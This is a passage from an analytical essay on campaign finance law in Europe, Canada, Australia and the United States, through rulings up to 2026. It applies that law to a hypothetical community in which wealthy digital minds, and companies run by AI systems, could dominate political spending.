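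In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that Britain could try to keep candidates on an equal footing. It still ruled for Bowman by 14 votes to six, because the £5 spending limit was in practice a complete barrier to informing the voters of Halifax, while newspapers remained free to support any candidate. Britain later raised the limit to £500. Feasby (2003) discusses the ruling together with *Libman*, which the government lost for much the same reason.

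The same court later accepted Britain's complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which applies at all times. The case arose because Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. When the case was before Britain's highest court in 2008, Lord Bingham warned that without restrictions elections could "become little more than an auction".

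In 2013 the European court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority gave weight to the special power of broadcasting and to Parliament's long study of the issue. The group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet, and could appear on radio and television programmes. The majority also doubted that a spending cap would work as well as a ban, because rich organisations could set up many similar groups and buy advertising time through each. The dissenters thought the ban too broad, because it applied to a small charity as well as to the powerful interests that worried Parliament.

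A ban on political advertising can also harm the people the equality rationale is meant to help. In *TV Vest v. Norway* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Norway for fining a television station that had broadcast advertisements for a small pensioners' party. The large parties got plenty of news coverage, but this one got hardly any, so paid advertising was its only way to reach viewers through television.

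### What a court would ask about very rich digital members

No court has considered a spending cap for digital members, so applying these rulings to them is an inference. It assumes that digital members would have the same constitutional protection as humans.

A court would first need to find a risk that other members could not make themselves heard. In the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members, the digital members would provide about 91% of political spending. Under *Harper*, that share would probably be enough to show a reasoned apprehension of unfairness, even without proof that the money had changed a vote. The risk would be clearer if everyone competed for a few television slots than if advertising space were almost unlimited.

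The government would then have to show that its limit was proportionate. It could not simply copy a limit that worked among humans, because the number of rich spenders matters as well as the size of each budget. The table below assumes that the same cap applies to every member's total political spending, that humans still spend $100 each, and that each digital member spends the full cap or its $1 million budget, whichever is lower.

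| Cap on each member | Total digital spending | Digital share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | about 91% |
| $150,000 | $150 million | 60% |
| $10,000 | $10 million | about 9% |
| $100 | $100,000 | about 0.1% |

A cap of $150,000, as in *Harper*, would leave the digital members with most of the spending. The judges in *Harper* anticipated this kind of problem when they criticised the trial judge for paying too little attention to how many third parties there might be and whether they could act together. They also upheld a rule that stopped a third party from splitting in two to get a second allowance. That rule would be much harder to apply to minds that can copy themselves.

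The $100 cap would give everyone the same budget, but might fail for the same reason as the £5 limit in Bowman. A court would need to know whether a digital member with $100 could still inform voters, for example by publishing articles online or joining with others. The $10,000 cap looks easier to defend, because it would sharply reduce the digital members' share of spending and still let each of them pay for a small campaign. The government would also have to explain why it had not chosen a milder measure. Public funding of $900 for each human, all of it spent on politics, would match the digital members' total without restricting anyone, but it would cost $900 million a year.

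A cap that applied only to digital members would need further justification. New South Wales could single out property developers because their profits depended heavily on planning decisions and the state had a history of problems with them. A government would need comparable evidence about digital members, and their wealth alone might not justify the cap if some humans were just as rich.

Human politicians would also have an interest in silencing digital critics. If they set a very low spending cap for digital members and left their own parties free to spend, a court that followed the 2025 Canadian ruling could strike down the cap, because human voters have a right to hear the digital members' arguments too.

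## The case that equality cannot justify limits on political speech

The US Supreme Court shares the Canadian judges' concern for what voters can hear, but since 1976 it has held that a government may not limit political spending to make citizens' influence more equal. It relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to pass laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Under the Court's current rulings, a government may limit political money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption or its appearance.

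### Why a government might have to leave rich speakers alone

Speaking to a large audience costs money. The car dealer who opposes the parking tax can complain to his neighbours for nothing, but to reach the whole city he has to pay for airtime, printing or staff. If the council let him hold any opinion but forbade him to spend more than $50 spreading it, few people would hear his case. Critics of the court often reply, correctly, that money is not speech, but a government that let newspapers print anything and capped their spending on paper and ink would still be restricting the press.

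A cap also affects listeners. The bus driver might learn something useful about the tax from the dealer's advertisements, and remains free to check their claims, ignore them or vote the other way. A cap lets officials decide how much of an argument voters may hear.

Challengers may need money most, because voters already know the people in office. In 1968 Senator Eugene McCarthy ran against President Lyndon Johnson in opposition to the Vietnam War, with the help of large gifts from a few rich supporters, including Stewart Mott, a General Motors heir. McCarthy and Mott later joined the lawsuit that led to the court's first major ruling on campaign spending.

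Defenders of free spending also distrust the politicians who would choose which advantages to limit, because politicians know which ones they and their rivals have. A cap on advertising, for example, does not limit the influence of a newspaper owner, a famous actor, a union with 10,000 volunteers or a mayor who often appears on the news. Australia's 1991 broadcasting law, which favoured the established parties, shows that this suspicion is reasonable. But Australian judges struck that law down, so courts can catch at least some abuses without rejecting every limit.

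The argument from listeners is weakest where attention is scarce. If digital members book every advertising slot before an election, their last few advertisements tell voters little and keep humans' advertisements off the air. Websites have no fixed number of slots, but their readers have limited time. A defender of free spending can answer that the government should then pay for more speech by humans, which it can do without silencing anyone.

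### From *Buckley* to super PACs

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress limited contributions and expenditures in federal elections. Nobody could give a candidate more than $1,000 per election or spend more than $1,000 a year on independent advocacy for or against a particular candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on contributions and struck down the limit on expenditures.

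The court thought a contribution limit restricts speech only slightly, because even a small gift expresses support for a candidate, and that limits were justified because a large gift may buy a favour. An expenditure limit directly reduces how many issues people can discuss, how deeply they can discuss them and how many others they can reach. Independent spending also seemed less useful for bribery, since the candidate does not control it. The government had also argued that the limits would equalise citizens' influence, but the court called restricting some voices to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". It upheld public funding for presidential campaigns and struck down limits on how much of their own money candidates could spend.

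The justices came closest to accepting the equality rationale in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). Michigan barred corporations from using their general funds for independent expenditures on state candidates. The court upheld the ban because legal advantages help corporations accumulate money, and a corporation's wealth is a poor measure of how many people agree with its politics. The majority denied that it was equalising speakers, but its reasoning would apply just as well to 1,000 digital members with a billion dollars, whose budget is also a poor measure of how many people share their views.

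The court overruled *Austin* twenty years later, in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a hostile documentary about Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts. The court ruled for the corporation by five votes to four. The majority pointed out that newspaper companies also have fortunes unrelated to public support for their opinions, so the reasoning in *Austin* could have justified restricting the press. It also held that independent expenditures do not cause corruption or the appearance of it. According to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026), the justices split along ideological lines in this case and in the major campaign finance cases that followed.

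Within three months, a federal appeals court in Washington extended the reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It held that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The ruling led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

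### Matching funds, total donations and candidates' loans

Arizona tried to help poorer candidates without capping anyone's spending. It gave an initial grant to candidates for state office who accepted public funding. If a privately funded rival spent more than the grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate about one more dollar for each dollar above that amount, until the candidate's public funding reached three times the original grant. Spending by independent groups in the rival's favour counted as part of the rival's spending.

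In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down this scheme by five votes to four. The majority thought the scheme penalised privately funded candidates and their supporters, because each new advertisement they bought would bring money to opposing candidates. It also held that equalising candidates' resources could not justify this burden. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Arizona had subsidised more speech without restricting anyone's.

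Kagan's reply is good if the First Amendment exists mainly to give listeners more to hear. Some rich candidates might have said less to avoid funding their opponents' replies, but voters would have heard both sides of whatever they did say. The majority's view makes more sense if the aim is to stop governments from placing any burden on speech.

In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the court struck down, by five votes to four, a limit on one person's total donations to all federal candidates, parties and committees, which stood at $123,200 for the 2013–2014 election cycle. It left the limit on gifts to each candidate in place. The justices behind the leading opinion saw no reason why a gift too small to corrupt the ninth candidate would corrupt a tenth. They also held that the government may target only quid pro quo corruption. In their view, donors may hope for gratitude and access, and politicians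 may respond to their supporters' concerns. The Australian judges in *McCloy* treated dependence on rich patrons as a kind of corruption, but the American justices saw much the same responsiveness as part of democracy.

*FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) concerned a federal law that let a campaign use no more than $250,000 in post-election contributions to repay a candidate's loans to it. Senator Cruz lent his campaign $260,000 to challenge the law. The government argued that these contributions are especially dangerous because the money goes personally to someone who has already won. The Supreme Court struck down the limit 6–3, partly because the government could not identify a single corrupt bargain of this kind.

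### The 2026 ruling on party spending

A party makes a coordinated expenditure when it consults a candidate about the spending, for example by paying for an advertisement whose script the campaign has approved. Until 2026, the limit on a national party committee's coordinated spending was $65,300 for most House candidates and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The Supreme Court had upheld such limits in 2001, in *Colorado II*.

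Republican committees and two politicians, including the future vice president JD Vance, challenged the limits in 2022. The FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al* explains that the appeals court upheld them because only the Supreme Court could overrule *Colorado II*. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with the challengers, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the limits.

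On 30 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices struck down the limits and overruled *Colorado II* in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion considered four aims that might justify the limits. Congress had originally wanted to reduce campaign spending, but Kavanaugh held that it may not decide how much political speech is too much, or level the electoral playing field. He also rejected the aim of protecting candidates from their own parties, since persuading its candidates is part of what a party does.

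The third possible aim was to reduce the influence of rich donors. Kavanaugh held that preventing "influence, ingratiation, gratitude, access, or the like" is not a permissible reason to restrict campaign money. This conflicts directly with the fair value of the political liberties, because Rawls wanted to prevent rich citizens from having greater influence even when no one takes a bribe.

Kavanaugh took the fourth aim more seriously. A donor might evade the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a large sum to the party, which could then spend it on that candidate. He accepted that the government may prevent this, but thought it already had enough ways to do so. The limits on gifts to candidates remain, parties must disclose their donations and spending, and a gift to a party counts as a gift to a candidate if the donor earmarks it for that candidate. Most states let parties coordinate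 freely with state candidates, and Kavanaugh saw no evidence that this had led to corruption.

He added that the limits had weakened parties compared with outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, political action committees raised over $15.7 billion and parties raised $2.7 billion. The ruling did not address the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups.

Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the ruling would allow the bargains that the majority agreed Congress may prevent, and she used an imaginary presidential candidate, John Smith, to show how. She did not defend the equality rationale.

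A donor may give Smith's own campaign $7,000, counting the primary and the general election. Smith can also set up a joint fundraising committee with his national party and its 50 state parties. The donor may then write one cheque for $551,300, made up of the $7,000 for the campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. State parties often pass their shares to the national party within a day or two. Under the old limits, the party could spend little of this money on Smith's bills. Now it can pay for his advertising, rent and catering, so the donor can provide about 80 times the official limit.

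Kagan thought the remaining safeguards would not stop a corrupt bargain. Smith could offer to subsidise a donor's business in return for a gift to the joint committee, and the donor would not need to earmark it. Disclosure would reveal the gift but not the promise. Kavanaugh replied that the party, not the donor, decides how to use the money, and that any agreement to direct it to Smith would break the earmarking rules.

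Kagan better explains how a bargain could work, since Smith only has to value the gift and expect to benefit from most of it. The states' experience gives the majority some support, but corrupt bargains are secret, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. The disagreement is partly about who should bear that uncertainty. In *Harper*, the Canadian court let Parliament act on a reasoned apprehension of harm, whereas the American majority required the government to show more than a guess.

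Striking down a limit can also favour one side, although it does keep legislators from choosing whom to restrict. Kavanaugh said the ruling treats all parties equally, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Comm'n* expects it to help Republicans more, because they rely more on large contributions.

### Rawls's and Post's criticisms

Rawls argued in his 1981 lecture that the court in *Buckley* had overlooked the need for a fair political procedure and had come close to treating elections as a contest in which people may properly use whatever unequal resources they have. He compared the decision with early twentieth-century rulings in which the court struck down labour laws, treating workers and employers as free to bargain even though one side was far stronger.

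Rawls thought limits on political money must leave the content of speech alone, place no undue burden on any political group and be a rational way of securing fair value. A defender of *Buckley* can reply that a fair-minded legislature would meet these conditions, but that the people who write campaign laws are usually running for re-election. Rich speakers can drown out their opponents, but they lack the government's power to fine or imprison them.

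Defenders can also say that public funding protects fair value without restricting anyone's speech. But such funding could more easily guarantee everyone a hearing than give everyone the roughly equal chances that Rawls wanted.

The legal scholar Robert Post tried to justify limits without relying on equality. In his 2014 book *Citizens Divided*, he agreed with the court that the government should not equalise voices in public debate. He argued that the First Amendment protects this debate so that citizens can see the government as responsive to public opinion. Debate can serve this purpose only if elections produce officials whom the public trusts to pay attention to public opinion. Post called this condition electoral integrity, and argued that a government may limit campaign money to protect it.

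Post's argument could apply to the digital members even if they never bribed anyone. If they provided 91% of all political money, humans might stop believing that legislators listened to them, and for Post that loss of trust would be a reason to act. His argument would not support a cap if humans still trusted their legislators, however unequal the spending was.

The majority in *Citizens United* had already rejected a similar concern. It reasoned that anyone who spends money to persuade voters assumes that voters have the final say, so more advertising should not make voters give up on democracy. Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that voters would become cynical. Post's view rightly treats the effect on voters as a question of fact, which the majority's reasoning cannot settle. But people may distrust elections for reasons unrelated to money. A majority of citizens could also silence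 an unpopular group, which digital minds might well be, by saying that it no longer trusted any politician the group supported.

### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, about three quarters of Maine's voters approved a law that bars anyone from giving a political action committee more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local elections. The law does not cap what the committee may spend. Equal Citizens, a nonprofit led by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, helped write it, hoping to bring a case on super PACs before the Supreme Court and test how far *Citizens United* extends.

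Two committees sued, and in July 2025 the US District Court for the District of Maine permanently blocked the cap in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*. Maine had cited two criminal cases in which candidates and donors allegedly used a super PAC for corrupt bargains. The judge accepted that a gift to a super PAC could be one half of such a bargain. But *Citizens United* had held that independent expenditures pose too little danger of corruption to justify limiting them, and she thought a gift to a group that makes them is one step further from the candidate. She also held that the vote and a survey about public suspicion could not justify the law, because the Supreme Court had not accepted the appearance of corruption as a reason to limit the spending itself.

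Maine and Equal Citizens appealed. Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, argues that courts since *SpeechNow* have confused the super PAC's relationship to the candidate with the donor's. The law keeps a super PAC from coordinating its spending with a candidate, but nothing comparable separates the candidate from the donor. Suppose a senator promises a digital member a tax cut in return for $1 million to a super PAC that supports her. The gift is part of a bribe even though the super PAC knows nothing about the promise, buys its advertisements independently, and spends all its money lawfully.

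Lessig's example undermines the claim that a gift to a super PAC must be less corrupting than the group's own spending. It does not prove that a cap is necessary, since bribery is already a crime and most large donors may have made no bargain. But the same is true of large gifts to candidates, and the Supreme Court still allows Congress to limit those.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 29 July 2026. Davis (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs* that Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for one candidate would at least look corrupt. The committees' lawyer, Charles Miller, replied to the state that only money a candidate controls raises a problem of corruption. He called the rest "simply influence and access", according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals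 court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions*.

Miller also told the court it was "game over" because a sentence in Kavanaugh's June opinion described super PACs as having a right to receive and spend unlimited money. Lessig replied that the June case concerned expenditures, while Maine's law limits contributions. The sentence helps Miller, but Kavanaugh was explaining why parties had become weaker than outside groups. The justices did not have to decide whether a state may cap contributions to those groups.

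The First Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. If it upholds the cap, it will contradict the other federal appeals courts that have considered the question, and the Supreme Court will probably have to settle it. But Maine would have won by arguing that the cap prevents corruption, and the equality rationale would remain unavailable.

### What a very rich digital member could do

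Suppose US federal rules applied to the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members, and the digital members had the same First Amendment rights as human citizens. No court has decided whether digital minds have those rights. Digital minds from outside the community might have weaker rights, since *Bluman v. FEC* allows Congress to bar most foreign nationals from spending on elections.

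| Use of the money | Limit for each digital member | Most that all 1,000 could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advertisements | None | $1 billion |
| Gifts to a super PAC | None | $1 billion |
| Gifts to one candidate's campaign | $7,000 | $7 million |
| One cheque each to a candidate's joint fundraising committee | $551,300 | About $551 million |

The limit on gifts to a candidate would still have some effect. If every member supported the same candidate and the humans gave her their full $100 million, the digital members could provide only about 7% of her direct contributions. But through a joint fundraising committee, they could provide about 85% of the combined total. Since the 2026 ruling, her party could spend most of that money on her campaign.

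A digital member could also run for office and spend its entire fortune on its own campaign. Or it could buy $1 million of advertisements supporting a senator, who could then return its calls before anyone else's and listen sympathetically to its views on tax. It could not lawfully offer her the money in exchange for her vote on a tax bill, or plan the advertisements with her campaign and claim they were independent.

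Maine's cap, if it survives, would change less than its supporters might hope. Each digital member could give a super PAC only $5,000 a year, so together they could give it at most $5 million a year. But each could still spend its full $1 million on its own advertisements, because the cap applies only to gifts.

*Buckley* allows public funding, so the community could give each human a fixed grant of $900 to match the digital members' billion dollars. But if the digital members doubled their spending to $2 billion, a grant that rose automatically in response would face the objection that defeated Arizona's scheme. To match the higher spending, the community would have to predict it and set the grant at $1,900 in advance.

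## Barring non-members from political spending

The membership argument holds that self-government belongs to the members of a political community, so they may stop outsiders from taking part in it. When a housing cooperative elects its board, for example, members might disagree about how much each candidate should spend, but few would think that the developer across the road had a right to pay for leaflets. The argument concerns who spends the money, so it applies to an outsider's $20 gift as much as to a billion-dollar one.

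Membership could greatly affect how much rich digital minds may spend on politics. As members with full constitutional rights, the 1,000 digital minds could spend their billion dollars freely on independent advertisements in American elections. If they were foreigners, Congress could forbid them to spend anything on electing or defeating a candidate.

### *Bluman v. FEC*

Congress built the American ban on foreign money in stages. In 1966 it barred agents of foreign governments from giving to candidates. In 1974 it extended the ban to all foreign citizens except lawful permanent residents, immigrants with the right to stay indefinitely. In 2002, after a Senate committee found that the Chinese government had tried to influence American elections, Congress extended the ban to independent expenditures and gifts to parties.

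Two foreign citizens on temporary visas challenged the ban. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer, wanted to give money to President Barack Obama and two other politicians, and to print flyers supporting Obama to hand out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to support Republicans, including the National Republican Senatorial Committee. Both argued that they lived, worked and paid taxes in New York, Courthouse News reported.

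A panel of three federal judges dismissed the suit. Brett Kavanaugh's opinion in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011) relied on earlier Supreme Court rulings that let governments bar foreign citizens from serving on juries or working as police officers, probation officers and public school teachers. Those rulings allow a government to reserve for citizens any activity "intimately related to the process of democratic self-government". Kavanaugh reasoned that paying for an election campaign is at least as close to self-government as supervising people on probation. He assumed that the ban had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and fit that interest closely, and concluded that it passed.

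Bluman and Steiman pointed out that children, American corporations and citizens of other states may spend money on an election in which they cannot vote. Kavanaugh answered that all three groups belong to the American political community and that foreign citizens do not. That community is therefore wider than the electorate, so a digital mind could in principle belong to it without being able to vote.

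They also asked why Congress had exempted permanent residents if foreign money was so dangerous. Kavanaugh replied that permanent residents have a long-term stake in the country and may serve in its armed forces. He wrote that temporary visitors have only a short-term interest in the country and owe their primary loyalty to another.

The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion, which upheld the result but did not necessarily endorse Kavanaugh's reasons. He did not decide whether Congress could extend the ban to permanent residents, and warned that this would raise "substantial questions". He also did not decide whether Congress could ban foreigners from issue advocacy, which is speech about a political question that does not ask people to vote for or against a particular candidate, but he read the existing law as permitting it. A foreign citizen may therefore pay for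 an advertisement arguing that taxes on computing are too high, but not for one urging voters to re-elect a senator who promises to cut them.

This gap could let in a great deal of money. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* describes how Concord, a company that prosecutors accused of helping Russia interfere in American politics, cited *Bluman* in its defence. The indictment alleged payments of $1.25 million a month for projects such as fake social media accounts. Concord's lawyers argued that foreigners may lawfully pay for such political speech if it does not expressly support or oppose a candidate.

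### Can both of Kavanaugh's rulings be right?

Kavanaugh also wrote the Supreme Court's 2026 opinion on party spending, which seems to conflict with *Bluman*. In *Bluman*, he treated preventing a group of people from influencing elections as a compelling aim. In the 2026 opinion, he wrote that limits on a party's campaign spending "necessarily abridge" its freedom of speech, and that reducing donors' influence could not justify them.

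He had already offered a way to reconcile them. *Bluman*, he wrote, raised the question of who belongs to the political community, which comes before the usual debates about campaign finance and is separate from them. He also noted that the ban's purpose was to prevent foreign influence, not corruption. On this view, the government owes outsiders no influence, even though it may not ration influence among members.

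That makes the two rulings consistent, but it fits less well with *Citizens United*, which relied partly on the value of speech to voters, whoever the speaker is. New Yorkers would have learned as much about Obama from Bluman's flyer as from the same flyer handed out by a citizen. *Contextualizing Corruption*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, notes that many commentators see this tension, and describes the rulings Kavanaugh relied on as remnants of a "more xenophobic age".

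A defender of *Bluman* can answer that the cooperative's members may be able to judge the developer's leaflets and still want to settle the election among themselves, so the ban does not depend on voters being gullible. That is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that more speech always makes voters better off. Someone who accepts this reasoning for foreigners needs another reason to reject every limit on rich citizens' spending, and the obvious one is that citizens have a right to take part. The case for a ban then depends heavily on correctly deciding who counts as a member.

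### Ohio's permanent residents

Kavanaugh had left open whether a ban on political spending by foreign nationals could cover permanent residents. In 2024 Ohio's legislature barred all foreign nationals, which it defined to include permanent residents, from giving to candidates in state elections and from spending money on candidates or statewide ballot measures. Two permanent residents, a citizen married to one, and two nonprofits sued. A district court blocked the law because it thought the ban on permanent residents probably violated the First Amendment.

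On 16 September 2025, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that order by two votes to one. It held in *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership et al. v. Yost et al* (2025) that Ohio would probably win on the free speech claims. The plaintiffs dropped the suit that November, so the courts never reached a final judgment.

The two judges in the majority admitted they were not sure that the Supreme Court's precedents gave a clearly right or wrong answer, because the justices seem to apply strict scrutiny in both a relaxed and a rigorous form. Under the relaxed form, which they thought fitted this case better, Ohio did not need evidence. It could rely on the common-sense argument that permanent residents' spending counts as foreign influence because they are not citizens.

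The same judges argued that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment protects only "citizens" from state governments that restrict their speech. If the Supreme Court adopted this view, a digital mind without citizenship would have no such protection from a state, however long it had lived there.

Judge Andre Mathis dissented, noting that Ohio had about 160,000 permanent residents, about 90,000 of them eligible for citizenship. Permanent residents pay taxes and serve in the armed forces, and by his count no other state had barred them from political spending when Ohio acted. Ohio had offered only media reports and speculation about foreign money in its 2023 elections, which in his view did not justify silencing people who had made the country their home.

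The ban looks particularly harsh because Ohio forbids a permanent resident to give $10 to a candidate for governor, even though she may enlist and die for the United States. Military service can hardly be a condition of political rights, since most citizens never serve, but it is good evidence against the assumption that a permanent resident's loyalty lies elsewhere. That assumption was a large part of Kavanaugh's reason for excluding temporary visitors.

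Ohio could reply that a resident who wants a political voice should apply for citizenship. This is a fair answer to the 90,000 who were already eligible and a weaker one to the other 70,000, and it would not work for a digital mind that had no way to become a citizen.

### Maine's foreign-owned companies

Ohio's law let domestic companies with foreign owners keep spending. Maine's voters tried to stop some such companies in 2023, when 86% approved a ban on election spending by foreign governments and the companies they influence. The ban covers any company in which a foreign government, or a company it mostly owns, holds at least 5%, and any company in which a foreign government takes part in decisions about election spending.

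The voters had in mind the state's two main electricity companies, Central Maine Power and Versant. Central Maine Power and its affiliates gave nearly $73 million to political committees between 2013 and 2023, a period that included several fights over a power line from Canada. A Spanish corporation owned most of Central Maine Power's parent company, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund indirectly held between 7% and 11% of Central Maine Power. Versant, which is owned by the Canadian city of Calgary, gave over $16 million in about three years.

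A federal judge blocked the law in February 2024. According to Maine Public (2024), she could not reconcile it with *Citizens United* because it would silence a company with American directors and executives. In July 2025 the First Circuit, in *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics*, agreed that the law was probably unconstitutional.

The appeals court assumed that Maine had a compelling interest in preventing foreign influence, but thought the 5% threshold covered too many companies. A foreign shareholder may be entirely passive, and Maine had no evidence that Qatar had tried to steer Central Maine Power's political spending. The company had its own strong reasons to spend, since ballot measures threatened a project that had already cost $450 million, and another measure proposed to seize all the company's assets. Maine's best evidence concerned a company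 that the province of Quebec owned outright. That evidence might justify a ban on wholly foreign-owned companies, but not a 5% threshold.

Judge Seth Aframe went further in a separate opinion. He argued that a state may prevent foreign participation but not foreign influence on an American speaker. Every speaker picks up ideas from somewhere, and an American company persuaded by a foreign government still makes its own decision. In Aframe's view, only foreign control of the company would change this.

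When the case returned to the district court, Versant (2025) argued that Maine has no legitimate interest in protecting an American speaker from a foreign government's influence. Free Speech For People (2026), a campaign group that supports the ban, replied that a company's speech rights come from its shareholders, because *Citizens United* treated corporations as "associations of citizens". A company can fire its employees for what they say, so its own right to speak can hardly come from them. The group warned that, without the ban, a hostile government could buy an American company, appoint American directors and order them to spend millions on elections.

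Aframe's exception for control would cover that example if anyone could prove that the order was given. But the group is right that a company's managers may know what a large shareholder wants without being told. Erikson (2026) reports in *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's* decision that the district judge had permanently blocked important parts of the law by mid-October 2026.

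Other states have used even broader definitions of a foreign company. Minnesota set its threshold at 1% foreign ownership, and a federal court struck that law down too. According to Steptoe's *Steps to Take as States Expand Foreign Influence Bans*, Indiana requires certifications from American companies that contribute to campaigns if they have received more than $50,000 from foreign sources in the past four years. A digital accountant with a few Canadian clients could easily exceed that amount.

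### Foreigner, resident or company?

No court has decided how these bans would apply to a digital mind, and their wording doesn't settle the question, so a legislature that wanted a clear rule would have to write one. Ohio's definition of a foreign national includes any "individual" who is not an American citizen or national. If only a human can be an individual, a digital mind is neither a citizen nor a foreigner, and that part of the ban does not cover it. If the digital mind is someone's property, its spending counts as its owner's.

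The reasons in *Bluman* are a better guide to what that rule should be. Suppose engineers in Ohio create a digital accountant that has only ever run on servers in Ohio, obeys the state's laws and pays its taxes. Under *Bluman*, living under the laws and paying tax cannot be enough to make it a member, because Bluman did both. But Bluman was in the country temporarily and could return to another political community. The accountant has no other home or competing loyalty, so it is much more like a permanent resident, or even someone born in Ohio. If Ohio excluded it, it could not take part in politics anywhere.

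The analogy with a permanent resident is weaker in other respects. The accountant might be able to move to servers abroad overnight if Ohio raised taxes, or run in several countries at once, which would make its stake in Ohio's future less certain. If it kept a backup copy, it would also risk little by serving in the military, so its service would be weaker evidence of commitment.

A foreign shareholder has to persuade or replace a company's managers, but a foreign developer with access to a digital mind's software might be able to change what the mind wants. That is closer to the control that worried Aframe than to ordinary influence. Banning political spending by digital minds that a foreign government or company can retrain at will would be easier to justify than banning it for all digital minds.

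How the law classified digital minds would also determine how much money reached elections. The table shows how current federal rules would apply to 1,000 digital minds with $1 million each, assuming that each mind in the last row acts through a separate American company.

| Legal status | Independent expenditures for a candidate | Gifts to that candidate's campaign | Issue advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
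| Foreign nationals | None | None | Up to $1 billion, unless Congress can ban it |
| Permanent residents | Up to $1 billion | Up to $7 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Owners of American companies | Up to $1 billion | None from the companies | Up to $1 billion |

Even under the strictest classification, the digital minds could spend ten times the humans' entire political budget of $100 million on issue advocacy. The two looser classifications would allow almost all of their spending. A ban on political spending by non-members therefore protects the fair value of members' political liberties only if it covers issue advocacy, or if issue advocacy has little effect on elections.

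The membership argument also does not settle whom a community should admit. If everyone who must obey the laws should have an equal say in them, as Rawls thought, then a visitor who can go home has only a weak complaint about being excluded, while a digital mind that must live under the laws permanently has a strong one, at least if it has Rawls's two moral powers. To exclude it fairly, the community would need a reason for denying it membership other than that it is not yet a member.

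### Companies that AI systems run

A digital mind, or even an AI system with no interests of its own, might not need membership to spend on politics if it could act through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law may already allow this. A person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a computer system's decisions, and then resign as the company's last member. The company could still own property and make contracts, with no human in charge.

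Lynn LoPucki accepted the possibility in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and warned that such companies would probably prosper first in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and doubted that courts would accept it. Scherer may well be right, since the scheme is largely untested. But an AI system could also run a company with human owners, if the shareholders kept their shares and left every decision to the software, including which candidates to support.

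Whether AI-run companies could claim corporate speech rights depends on where such rights come from. If they come from shareholders, as Free Speech For People argues, a company owned by American citizens would keep its rights even if an AI system made all its decisions, but a company with no human members would have none because it would not be an association of citizens. The First Circuit also gave weight to the fact that Maine's electricity companies are "entirely run by U.S. citizens", which would not be true of either kind of AI-run company.

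If speech is protected for its value to listeners, both kinds of company have a claim. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in *Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that existing free speech theory poses surprisingly few obstacles to protecting AI speakers, because so much of it concerns what audiences gain and what governments might suppress. A court that followed *Bluman* could still refuse protection, since Bluman lost even though his readers would have gained something from his speech.

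The company with human shareholders has the better case under current law. Its owners could lawfully choose the same advertisements themselves, and they do not obviously lose their rights by using software to choose them. A ban on digital outsiders is therefore easy to evade, because a digital mind that managed such a company could direct its political spending while the company relied on its shareholders' rights.

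Montana's Initiative 194 denies "artificial persons" the power to spend money on candidates, parties or ballot issues, regardless of who owns or runs them. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194* lists corporations, partnerships, trusts and nonprofits among these artificial persons. The theory, according to a supporter writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), is that companies have only the powers a state grants them, so the state can decline to grant the power to spend on politics.

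Montana's initiative to bar corporations from political spending passed on 3 November 2026 with 65% of the vote, and several nonprofits and the state Republican Party sued in federal court the same day (Winger 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*). The challengers have a strong argument, because *Citizens United* protects the spending Montana has tried to stop, and a state cannot usually remove a constitutional right by redefining a company's powers.

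If the initiative survives, it would cover all companies except news corporations, including those run by AI systems. It would not clearly cover a digital mind that spent money in its own name. An AI-run company could also pay its profits to a human shareholder, who could then spend all of them on political advertisements as a citizen.

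## Different political rights for minds that can be copied

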